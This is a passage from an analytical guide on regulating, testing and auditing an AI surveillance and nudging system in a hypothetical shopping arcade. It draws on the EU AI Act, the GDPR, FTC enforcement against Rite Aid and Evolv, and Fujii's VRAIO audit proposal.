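**Manipulation.** The Act bans "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if they distort people's behavior and meet the test of significant harm. A parallel ban, with the same test, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The Commission's example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. It considers significant harm unlikely because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit lasts. By that reasoning, an arcade could secretly steer smokers as long as it did them good, even though its visitors, unlike the chatbot's users,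 had not chosen to interact with the system. An operator that took the need for openness seriously would need a stricter rule than the law's.

**Social scoring.** The ban covers scoring people on their social behavior or personal characteristics when the score leads to worse treatment that is either in a setting "unrelated to the contexts in which the data was originally generated or collected" or "unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity". The Commission counts singling people out for extra inspections as worse treatment, even if it causes no particular damage. The ban still applies when a human takes part in the decision, if the AI's score plays a large enough role. An arcade that recognized returning smokers and had guards follow them for months could break the law, even though each alert on its own would be legal.

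The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition protects workers and students but not customers. The Commission treats shops as workplaces, so a camera pointed at the tills may not infer the cashiers' feelings. It allows cameras that use emotion recognition to detect potential robbers only if no employees are tracked and there are sufficient safeguards. The Act makes an exception "for medical or safety reasons", but the Commission limits this to protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't qualify.

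The ban covers emotions inferred from people's bodies or voices. Noticing that someone is smiling or waving an arm doesn't count, but concluding that a student is furious and about to become violent does, as does judging from an employee's voice whether she is cheerful. The ban is a good reason for the arcade's fighting rule to list punches and kicks rather than angry faces.

The Act also bans using only a person's profile or personality to predict that they will commit a crime. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the Commission considers that this ban generally doesn't cover private companies that profile people for ordinary business and safety purposes. Other laws still apply to anything the bans don't cover, and some emotion recognition systems must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

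The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left these bans unchanged. It also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

### Automated decisions and data protection

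Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorizes or that the person has explicitly consented to.

A sign that lights up for a minute doesn't come close to this threshold. Automatically banning someone from the arcade might reach it, particularly if they work there or need to walk through to catch a bus. A loudspeaker order to leave probably doesn't reach it, however humiliating it is.

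A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a guard is involved. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision even though another company made the final choice. A lawyer could likewise argue that an arcade's alerts are automated decisions if its guard confirms every one without looking.

Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes it as a prohibition with limited exceptions and objects that a reform proposed by the Commission would alter that. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the change appeared to be missing from an early compromise text by the member states. On 22 October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position for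 the whole reform the day before, but that the European Parliament still had to settle its own before talks could begin. An operator should follow the existing Article 22 and add the reform's outcome to the list of things it checks when a rule expires.

### A draft standard for nudging

European law leaves a lot of mild steering unregulated, and a voluntary standard could cover some of it. IEEE, a professional body for engineers, has been drafting one called P7008. The engineers who imagined a phone that suggests gender-neutral nouns were working on this standard.

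IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* covers systems that "adaptively influence behavior by subtle means". Organizations would have to follow set processes for designing, monitoring and evaluating such systems, and produce specific documents or other records as evidence that they had taken adequate steps to prevent harm. According to *Wanted*, a call for volunteers from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, the standard is meant to describe current and possible nudging techniques and set out how designers should make decisions openly, assess the risks of a nudge and measure its effects after launch. Its ethical basis is respect for "informed, non-coerced choice".

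For the arcade's lit signs, this might mean a description of the technique, an assessment of the risk to visitors with a tremor, and the results of the trial. These would be useful additions to the specification. But the published descriptions are about process, and an operator can carefully document a nudge it had no right to use. The standard also isn't designed for overt interventions such as locking doors or calling the police.

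No operator can comply with P7008 yet, because IEEE still lists it as an active project, not a published standard. A vendor that advertises a product as "P7008 compliant" is therefore claiming to follow a draft. IEEE approved the project in June 2017, and the original authorization, *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2017), was due to expire at the end of 2021. Meanwhile, IEEE has finished related standards on machines that imitate empathy and on buying AI systems, which appear in its *PARs Under Development*.

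### Vague terms

In 1992 Chicago made it a crime to ignore a police order to stop loitering if the police reasonably believed someone in the group belonged to a street gang. The city defined loitering as remaining "in any one place with no apparent purpose". In three years the police issued more than 89,000 dispersal orders and arrested more than 42,000 people. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in 1999. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out that, under the law, it made no difference whether a gang member and his father were standing near the baseball stadium to rob a fan or to see a famous player.

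Whether a purpose is "apparent" depends on who is judging, and in Chicago that was the police officer. If an operator writes "suspicious behavior" in a specification, the software or the guard decides what it means, and nobody can show that the operator broke its own rule. European law won't prevent this, since it lets shops look for suspicious customers.

The operator should replace such words with descriptions of acts that two strangers watching the same clip would both recognize. "Suspicious behavior near the shops" could become "trying the handles of three or more locked shops after closing". This rule will miss a thief who tries only two handles. A vague rule might catch that thief, but it would also catch people whose clothes or manner a guard dislikes, and they would have no specific wording to point to when they complained.

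### Growth in the list

Lists of behaviors tend to grow because adding an entry is easy, and each addition can seem small to someone who has already accepted the rest. Verkada's customers can describe a new event in ordinary language, so a shopkeeper who complains about skateboards in the morning could have an alert for them by lunchtime. Iran's reporting app first covered private cars, then expanded to taxis, ambulances and public transport.

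Wrong alerts add up even if every new detector is fairly accurate. Suppose the arcade has ten detectors, and each wrongly flags 0.1% of visitors, independently of the others. About 200 innocent visitors a day would set off at least one of them, compared with 20 for the smoking detector alone. An operator that checked each new rule separately might approve all ten without noticing the combined total. The specification should therefore also limit the total number of wrong alerts, so that a new rule has to fit within the limit or replace an old one.

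The EU's list of bans grew in 2026 too, but in a way an operator could copy. The amendment is dated, includes reasons for each addition and a definition of what the new bans do and don't cover, and came into force months before they applied. A ban on skateboards should likewise start with a complete entry and some time for skateboarders to object. If the operator needs to act before then, a guard can talk to the skateboarders.

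### Exemptions that sensors can't detect

The loitering rule exempts staff, but camera footage doesn't show who works there. If four cleaners work late every night and one visitor stays behind, software that flags all five has a precision of 20%, below the 25% the rule requires. The cleaners would also hear the closing message every night, despite being exempt.

For staff, the operator can give the system the missing information. If cleaners tap their badges when they start work, the system can hold back in their areas. Even if one cleaner forgets, precision rises to 50%.

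Badges are a bad solution for exemptions based on health or hardship. Suppose the operator bans sitting on one side of the fountain steps but exempts people who need to rest. A woman with a heart condition looks like anyone else sitting there, and she shouldn't have to register her illness with a shopping arcade to get a badge. If a guard asked, she would have to explain her illness to a stranger in front of other shoppers. The operator could avoid the question by putting a bench beside the steps for anyone to use.

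## Testing and auditing whether it holds back

The arcade's specification lets the no-smoking signs light up at most six times an hour. Whether the system keeps to that limit depends on software, settings and guards that visitors know nothing about. The operator should check compliance in four stages: a silent trial, staged tests, a limited launch, and an audit that continues for as long as the system runs. The responses first reach the public in the third stage, so the operator should fix any problems found in the first two before starting it.

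### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the cameras and software run in the real arcade with every response switched off. Visitors can read about the trial on notices at the entrances. A reviewer watches the clip that triggered each alert and notes whether anyone was smoking and what the system would have done.

This shows the operator what share of alerts about its own visitors are correct, which a vendor's figures can't. The smoking detector produces about 39 alerts a day, so four weeks yield about 1,090. If 48.7% of them are correct, the margin of error is about three percentage points. But four weeks of alerts in October reveal little about how often the detector will be correct with December's crowds.

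The alerts also don't show which smokers the software missed. It misses about one a day among 20,000 visitors, so a reviewer who watched random clips of unflagged people might not find one for weeks. It is quicker to have somebody stand in the hall for a few days, note every smoker they see, and compare the notes with the alerts.

Nobody hears or sees the system's responses during a silent trial, so the operator learns nothing about how people react to them. A reviewer who is watching live and sees a beating should call the guards, even if doing so affects the trial's data.

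### Staged tests

Next, people who have agreed to take part act out scenes in front of the cameras. Some pretend to smoke, while others chew pens, use inhalers or eat lollipops. Two friends hug, two others pretend to fight, and a cleaner without a badge works past closing time. The operator knows what each person did, so it can count missed cases directly. It can also test events that are too rare to wait for.

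Staged tests are the best way to find out whether the system treats some groups worse. Suppose ten people with a hand tremor each walk through the hall 50 times without smoking. If the software wrongly flags 2% of their walks, the operator should expect about ten wrong alerts, compared with fewer than one for ten people without a tremor. Each person moves in much the same way every time, so fifty people walking through ten times each would provide better evidence from the same number of walks.

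The test should include the guards. The operator can send a false alert, cancel it a minute later, and ask everyone who received it whether they know it was canceled. That drill might have exposed the weakness at Kenwood High School before the police arrived with guns.

Staged tests can't measure the system's precision in real use, because the operator decides how many of the actors smoke. Actors also tend to perform clear versions of an act, and a theatrical punch is easier to recognize than a scuffle in a crowd. The operator should run these tests when the arcade is closed, and nobody should use a prop gun where a passerby could see it and call the police.

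### The limited launch

In the third stage, the operator switches the responses on in one arcade for a few months, while a similar arcade elsewhere keeps its detector running silently for comparison. If the number of smokers falls from 20 a day to 15 in the first arcade and from 20 to 17 in the second, the signs account for about two of the five fewer smokers a day. The weather or a rise in tobacco prices may explain the other three.

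The operator already plans to leave the signs dark after a random half of detections, but that experiment covers only people who have lit a cigarette. Comparison with the second arcade helps show whether fewer people light up in the first place or fewer people come. A single comparison site is still weak evidence, since a new tobacconist next door could skew the result.

A regulator can monitor a launch as it happens, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner did during a 2024 trial in New Zealand supermarkets, where software compared shoppers' faces with a watchlist. Its *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* found that the trial complied with the country's Privacy Act. The office's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* also calls the technology effective at reducing harmful behavior, especially serious violence. Sagen, a critic,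 highlights accuracy problems described in the inquiry report in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. Both could be right, because a system can reduce violence and still accuse the wrong people, so evaluators have to measure benefits and errors separately.

A launch lasting a few months can't rule out rare disasters or slow changes. In the hospital data, hand-washing improved for 20 months before it declined.

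### The continuing audit

After the launch, an outside auditor should check a random sample of cases. The specification requires most clips to be deleted after seven days, so the auditor has to draw the sample every week. For smoking, the arcade keeps clips only during announced test weeks. The auditor should choose those weeks and tell the operator about them no earlier than visitors are told. If the signs light up much more often outside the test weeks, the operator may be behaving well only when someone is checking.

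The auditor needs six measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong interventions | Responses to people who had not done the act or were exempt, divided by all responses | A detector that misses most cases can still score well |
| Responses stronger than allowed | Responses that were not on the rule's list or broke its limits, divided by all responses | One serious breach looks tiny as a percentage |
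| Silence kept when required | Cases in which the system had to stay silent and did, divided by all such cases | Thousands of easy cases hide the hard ones |
| Missed cases | Real cases that the system should have caught but didn't, divided by all real cases | Nobody knows the total without an independent count |
| Differences between groups | Each measure above, worked out separately for each group | Small groups provide few cases |
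| Appeals upheld | Appeals decided in the visitor's favor, divided by all appeals decided | People who don't know about appeals never make one |

The third measure is the easiest to misuse, because the score can be high even when many alerts are wrong. The system stays silent for 99.9% of the people in the hall who don't smoke, yet about half its alerts are wrong. The auditor should instead measure silence on difficult cases, which is more informative. If actors chew pens or use inhalers in 200 staged scenes and the signs stay dark in 170, the score is 85%.

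The operator should publish all six figures and never combine them into one score, because catching more smokers could then offset scolding innocent people.

### Recording decisions not to act

If the no-smoking signs stay dark all day, nobody may have smoked, but it's also possible that a guard switched them off, the rule expired, or the software crashed that morning. A log that lists only responses looks the same in every case.

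The system should log every "do nothing" decision with the time, the proposed response, the condition that failed and the software version. If "waiting time too short" appears 300 times a week, the detector is probably reacting to brief gestures. A sudden drop in "guard has not confirmed" entries may mean that a guard has started approving everything.

The same need arises with camera alarms. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) presents software that detects when someone covers a security camera. A sudden loss of detail in the picture may mean a covered lens or only a change in lighting, and the software sets a flag when it classifies the loss as a lighting change. The paper recommends archiving that flag and any suppression of the alarm, because the final decision alone isn't enough for a later review. The paper is about camera health,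 but the same reasoning applies to systems that intervene in people's behavior.

Logging every time the system holds back reduces people's privacy, since most entries will concern people who did nothing wrong. The entries don't need to include faces, and most don't need a recorded clip.

They also can't cover cases in which the software noticed nothing, so the system could save ten randomly chosen minutes of hall footage each day for the auditor. If the arcade is open for twelve hours and a cigarette lasts five minutes, these samples will catch a missed smoker about once every two weeks. That is too rarely to measure the miss rate, but the footage would reveal a camera that had stopped working properly.

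### How many cases the auditor must check

Suppose the auditor checks 300 randomly chosen interventions and finds no error. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of finding no error in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 cases, the bound is about 1%. If the system's true error rate were 1%, the auditor would have only about a 5% chance of seeing 300 correct interventions in a row. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

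An auditor can easily find 300 cases of a common response. But the arcade has only one fight a week, so collecting 300 cases of guards responding to a fight would take almost six years. After one year without an error, the auditor could claim only that the error rate was probably below about 6%. If the guards called the police about a possible gun twice a year, collecting 300 calls would take 150 years.

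An operator therefore can't use its own record to prove that a rare response is safe. The auditor should review every case of that response instead of a sample, and the guards should practice with staged alerts. Operators that use the same software could also pool their records. A hundred arcades with one fight a week each would record 300 fights in three weeks, although the average could look good even if the guards at one arcade were careless.

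False alerts are much easier to check, because every visitor who isn't smoking is a test. A public correction for smoking would require the software to flag no more than one in 4,200 innocent visitors. Supporting that figure takes 12,600 innocent visitors without a wrong alert. The arcade gets that many in less than a day, and the auditor has to review only the alerts. But visitors on one day share the same light, weather and crowding, so the auditor should spread the check over many days. Supporting the same limit for visitors with a tremor would take 12,600 visits from them alone, about a month's worth.

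### Fujii's surprise audits

An audit is of little use if the operator can lie about why it used the system. Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, has proposed a way to make lying unprofitable, called the Verifiable Record of AI Output (VRAIO). Zorz (2026), in *Who watches the AI watching your street?*, describes how it would work on streets with enough cameras to follow people continuously:

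1. The AI system sits behind a barrier that no result can pass without permission.
2. Before a result leaves, the operator declares which cameras and what period it covers, and the purpose.
3. An independent body, the Recorder, compares the declaration with the legal rules and enters its decision in a ledger that is hard to alter. The Recorder can't see the footage or the result.
4. Auditors later pick some results without warning and compare them with the declarations.
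5. An operator that lied faces fines, prosecution or public disclosure of the violation.

In Fujii's example, an operator says it is looking for a missing child but uses the footage for something else. The Recorder would approve the request because the declared purpose is legitimate, so only the surprise audit could expose the lie.

Audits deter misuse if the expected penalty is greater than the gain. Let G be the gain from one misuse, *a* the chance of an audit, and F the penalty. If the operator keeps the gain even when caught, misuse brings in G − *a*F on average. Misuse doesn't pay if

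*a*F > G, or F > G / *a*

If a lie gains 2,000 euros and auditors check 5% of results, the penalty must exceed 40,000 euros to make lying unprofitable. If auditors recognize only half the lies they examine, it must exceed 80,000 euros. If the law caps the penalty at 30,000 euros and auditors recognize every lie, they must check at least 6.7% of results. Fujii told Zorz that no single audit rate or penalty suits every case, and that experience should guide both.

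The condition assumes that the operator is a business weighing its gains against the fine. It is of little use against an employee who uses the cameras to follow a former girlfriend, since his gain isn't financial and the company may pay the fine. An earlier version, *Governing AI Output in Autonomous Driving* (2025), adds large rewards for whistleblowers, which might help in such cases because colleagues often know things an auditor doesn't.

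In *No Trust Without Trust Infrastructure* (2026), Fujii adds a score for how well each result complies with the rules. The score is the probability that the purpose is legitimate multiplied by the probability that the content is legitimate given that purpose. A search for a missing child might score 0.95 for purpose. If the result included the movements of everyone who had been near the child, its content might score only 0.2, for an overall score of 0.19. Multiplying prevents a good purpose from excusing excessive content. But the paper leaves to future work how to combine facts in more complicated cases, so the scores could look more exact than they are.

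Fujii acknowledges other limits. Someone who gets around the barrier leaves no record, and the operators could come to control the Recorder. Auditors can check a claimed court order against the court's files, but they have no such record for checking a subjective judgment. They would often have this problem in the arcade, because no official file shows whether a shove was a joke.

VRAIO would also enforce unfair rules. If Iran adopted it for hijab enforcement, each report of a woman without a hijab could carry a truthful declaration and pass every audit. Fujii expects democratic procedures to correct bad rules, but countries without those procedures would lack this safeguard.

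VRAIO also falls short for testing restraint because it records only what a system releases, so a system that ignores a beating has nothing to declare. The arcade could still adopt VRAIO's best features. The system would declare the rule behind every response before giving it, an outside body would hold the log, and auditors would arrive unannounced. The arcade would also need the log of times the system did not respond.

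### An audit for nudging children

*An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023) covers social media and video games, where software can learn which sequence of nudges keeps a particular child playing. Its 20 groups of questions are mostly about how a company has prepared, whereas Fujii's auditors would compare individual results with what the operator declared.

Each question comes with the kind of evidence an auditor should ask for. For example, the auditor checks risk assessments to see whether the company keeps a catalog of its nudges and has looked for unintentional ones. The auditor examines the code and design to see whether the software generates new nudges as it runs, and tests the product to see whether children can tell when a nudge is under way. Other questions concern the ethics committee's experience, the training of developers, and whether parents, teachers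 and children have a say.

The questions about unintentional nudges are useful for an ambient system. The arcade's software has no rule about the teenagers on the steps, but they might leave if the signs lit up whenever they sat there. A reviewer who checked only the list of permitted responses would miss this effect.

Some of the framework's checks would be harmful in a public place. Under the framework, companies should check whether users belong to protected groups and how well they understand language. It acknowledges that this means collecting sensitive data. That might be justified in a game with an account for each child, but an arcade should not assess the language skills of passing teenagers.

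The framework has no passing score, and according to its text, nobody has yet shown that it is useful in practice. A company could answer every question well and still run a system that is wrong half the time. The arcade should use the questions before launch and rely on the six measures afterward.

### What regulators have required after failures

According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the pharmacy chain Rite Aid skipped almost every check described above. From 2012 to 2020, it used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC's complaint alleges that Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy beforehand or track false matches afterward, and that the software produced thousands of them. Employees acted on these matches by following customers, searching them, ordering them to leave, calling the police and accusing some of them in front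 of friends or family. False matches were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group.

The company settled without admitting or denying most of the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned it from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. Before using any other security system that analyzes people's bodies, voices or characteristic movements, Rite Aid had to meet these conditions, among others:

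- It assesses the risks in writing before launch and at least once a year.
- It tests the system as often, with consenting people and in realistic conditions, and measures whether errors vary with race, sex, age or disability.
- It records whether each output was wrong and what employees did because of it.
- It generally tells people when it takes a potentially harmful action against them because of an output.
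- It confirms each complaint within seven days and answers it within another 30.
- It stops using the system if it lacks sound scientific evidence that the outputs are likely to be accurate, or can't promptly remove a risk of substantial harm.

These conditions are a good model for the arcade, but it also needs a silent trial and a comparison site, which the order doesn't require. The order counts missed cases as errors, but a record of outputs is unlikely to include an alert the software never raised. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so the order now matters mainly as an example.

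In a later case, the FTC accused Evolv Technologies of making false claims about how well its AI scanners detect weapons. The settlement would ban unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. MyChesCo's *FTC Targets Evolv Technologies Over Alleged False Claims About AI Security Scanners* describes a school where a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone later used in a stabbing. The school then made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. An operator that changes a setting after a miss should test the system again, because earlier test results may no longer apply.

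The FTC has since become less demanding in some respects. DiResta's *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026) explains that a January 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to revisit measures taken under the previous administration's AI policy. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* reports that the FTC has set aside an order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, and now concentrates on false claims about AI products. The FTC may therefore be more likely to act against a vendor that exaggerates its system's accuracy than against an operator that never measures its system's accuracy.

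Australia has put more weight on preparation, and an operator with a good reason for its system can still break the law there by failing to write that reason down and tell people. The hardware chain Bunnings used facial recognition in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021, according to *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*, from the country's privacy regulator, the OAIC. In early 2026, a tribunal allowed the chain to do this without customers' consent. Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial* attributes the decision to Bunnings' evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft. But the tribunal also found that Bunnings had failed to notify people properly, and the OAIC says the company should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment.

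### People who stay away

None of the six measures counts a person who stops coming to the arcade. The system never responds to her, so there is no wrong intervention to record and nothing for her to appeal.

Research suggests that people give up lawful activities when they feel watched. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after June 2013, when leaks revealed how extensively the US government monitored the internet. Most of those readers were presumably just curious. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, more than a third of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where the police used live facial recognition. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behavior, and both studies concern surveillance by the state, which people may fear more than surveillance by a shopping arcade. *The city isn't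 uploading me to TikTok* (Todt, Kablo and colleagues, 2026) also lists subtle forms of self-censorship among the risks of city sensors.

Fujii has proposed a test for telling acceptance from resignation. He counts people as accepting a system only if they say they accept it, their reason is that it has done them no harm or has brought them a benefit, and they have not changed their routes, what they look up, what they say or which gatherings they attend. Someone who says yes because the cameras are impossible to avoid counts as resigned.

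Fujii's own earlier experiment falls short of that standard because nobody measured whether residents behaved differently. It put 11 cameras on streetlight poles and notified all 2,218 households in the area, and residents gave positive opinions. Fujii expects little avoidance if the information is properly controlled, but agrees that this needs testing. He proposes anonymous surveys and also wants to measure the opposite effect. For example, a woman might start walking through the arcade late at night because she feels safer.

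The test is strict, and it may be too strict about shoplifters, whose reasons for changing their route should not concern the operator. But when people who have done nothing wrong change their route, that is the harm that opinion polls miss.

The operator can check whether the system is driving people away without identifying anyone. Staff could count the people sitting on the fountain steps in both arcades before and after the launch. If the number falls by 30% in the first arcade and stays level in the second, the system is probably driving people away even though its specification does not target them. Staff should also survey people at the youth club and the bus stop, because a survey inside the arcade reaches only those who still come.

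### When to switch the system off

The order against Rite Aid required the company to stop if it could not remove "substantial" risks in time. An operator that wants to keep its system running can too easily decide that a risk is not substantial. The arcade should therefore set its conditions for stopping in advance, with numbers where possible.

| What happens | What the operator does |
|---|---|
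| The system gives a response that the rule doesn't allow | Switches off that rule the same day, until it has found and fixed the cause |
| A response has no entry in the log | Switches off all automatic responses the same day |
| Precision in a test week is below 40% for the signs or 25% for the closing message | Switches off that response and returns to a silent trial |
| Precision is too low for any one group that a response singles out | Redesigns the response or drops it |
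| The vendor updates the software, or anyone changes its sensitivity | Repeats the silent trial and the staged tests before using the responses again |
| The number of people on the steps falls by a fifth more than in the comparison arcade | Switches off the signs and messages, and asks those who left why |
| The trial doesn't show that the signs stop about 5% of smokers | Lets the smoking rule expire |

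The audit has to allow for chance. A test week produces about 273 smoking alerts. If the true precision were still 48.7%, the measured precision would fall below 40% by chance in only about one test week in 500, so the operator would have no good excuse for ignoring such a result. The closing message reaches far fewer people, so the auditor may need to combine several weeks of data before judging it.

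The operator should treat fight detection differently, because switching off the detector could leave a victim without help. If the software misses fights, the operator should tell the guards to watch the screens themselves, and keep showing the software's clips to the duty guard while looking for a better detector. If guards start confirming false alerts, the operator should retrain or replace those guards. If the operator has to switch the detector off during an update, it should put an extra guard on patrol.

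Any duty manager or the outside auditor should be able to switch off a response at once. Before it resumes, the operator should publish what went wrong and what has changed, and the auditor should agree.

When a rule expires permanently, the operator should turn off the signs and remove the smoking-detection software from the cameras. Otherwise, the software would keep scanning 20,000 people a day for cigarettes, with no permitted response if it found one.
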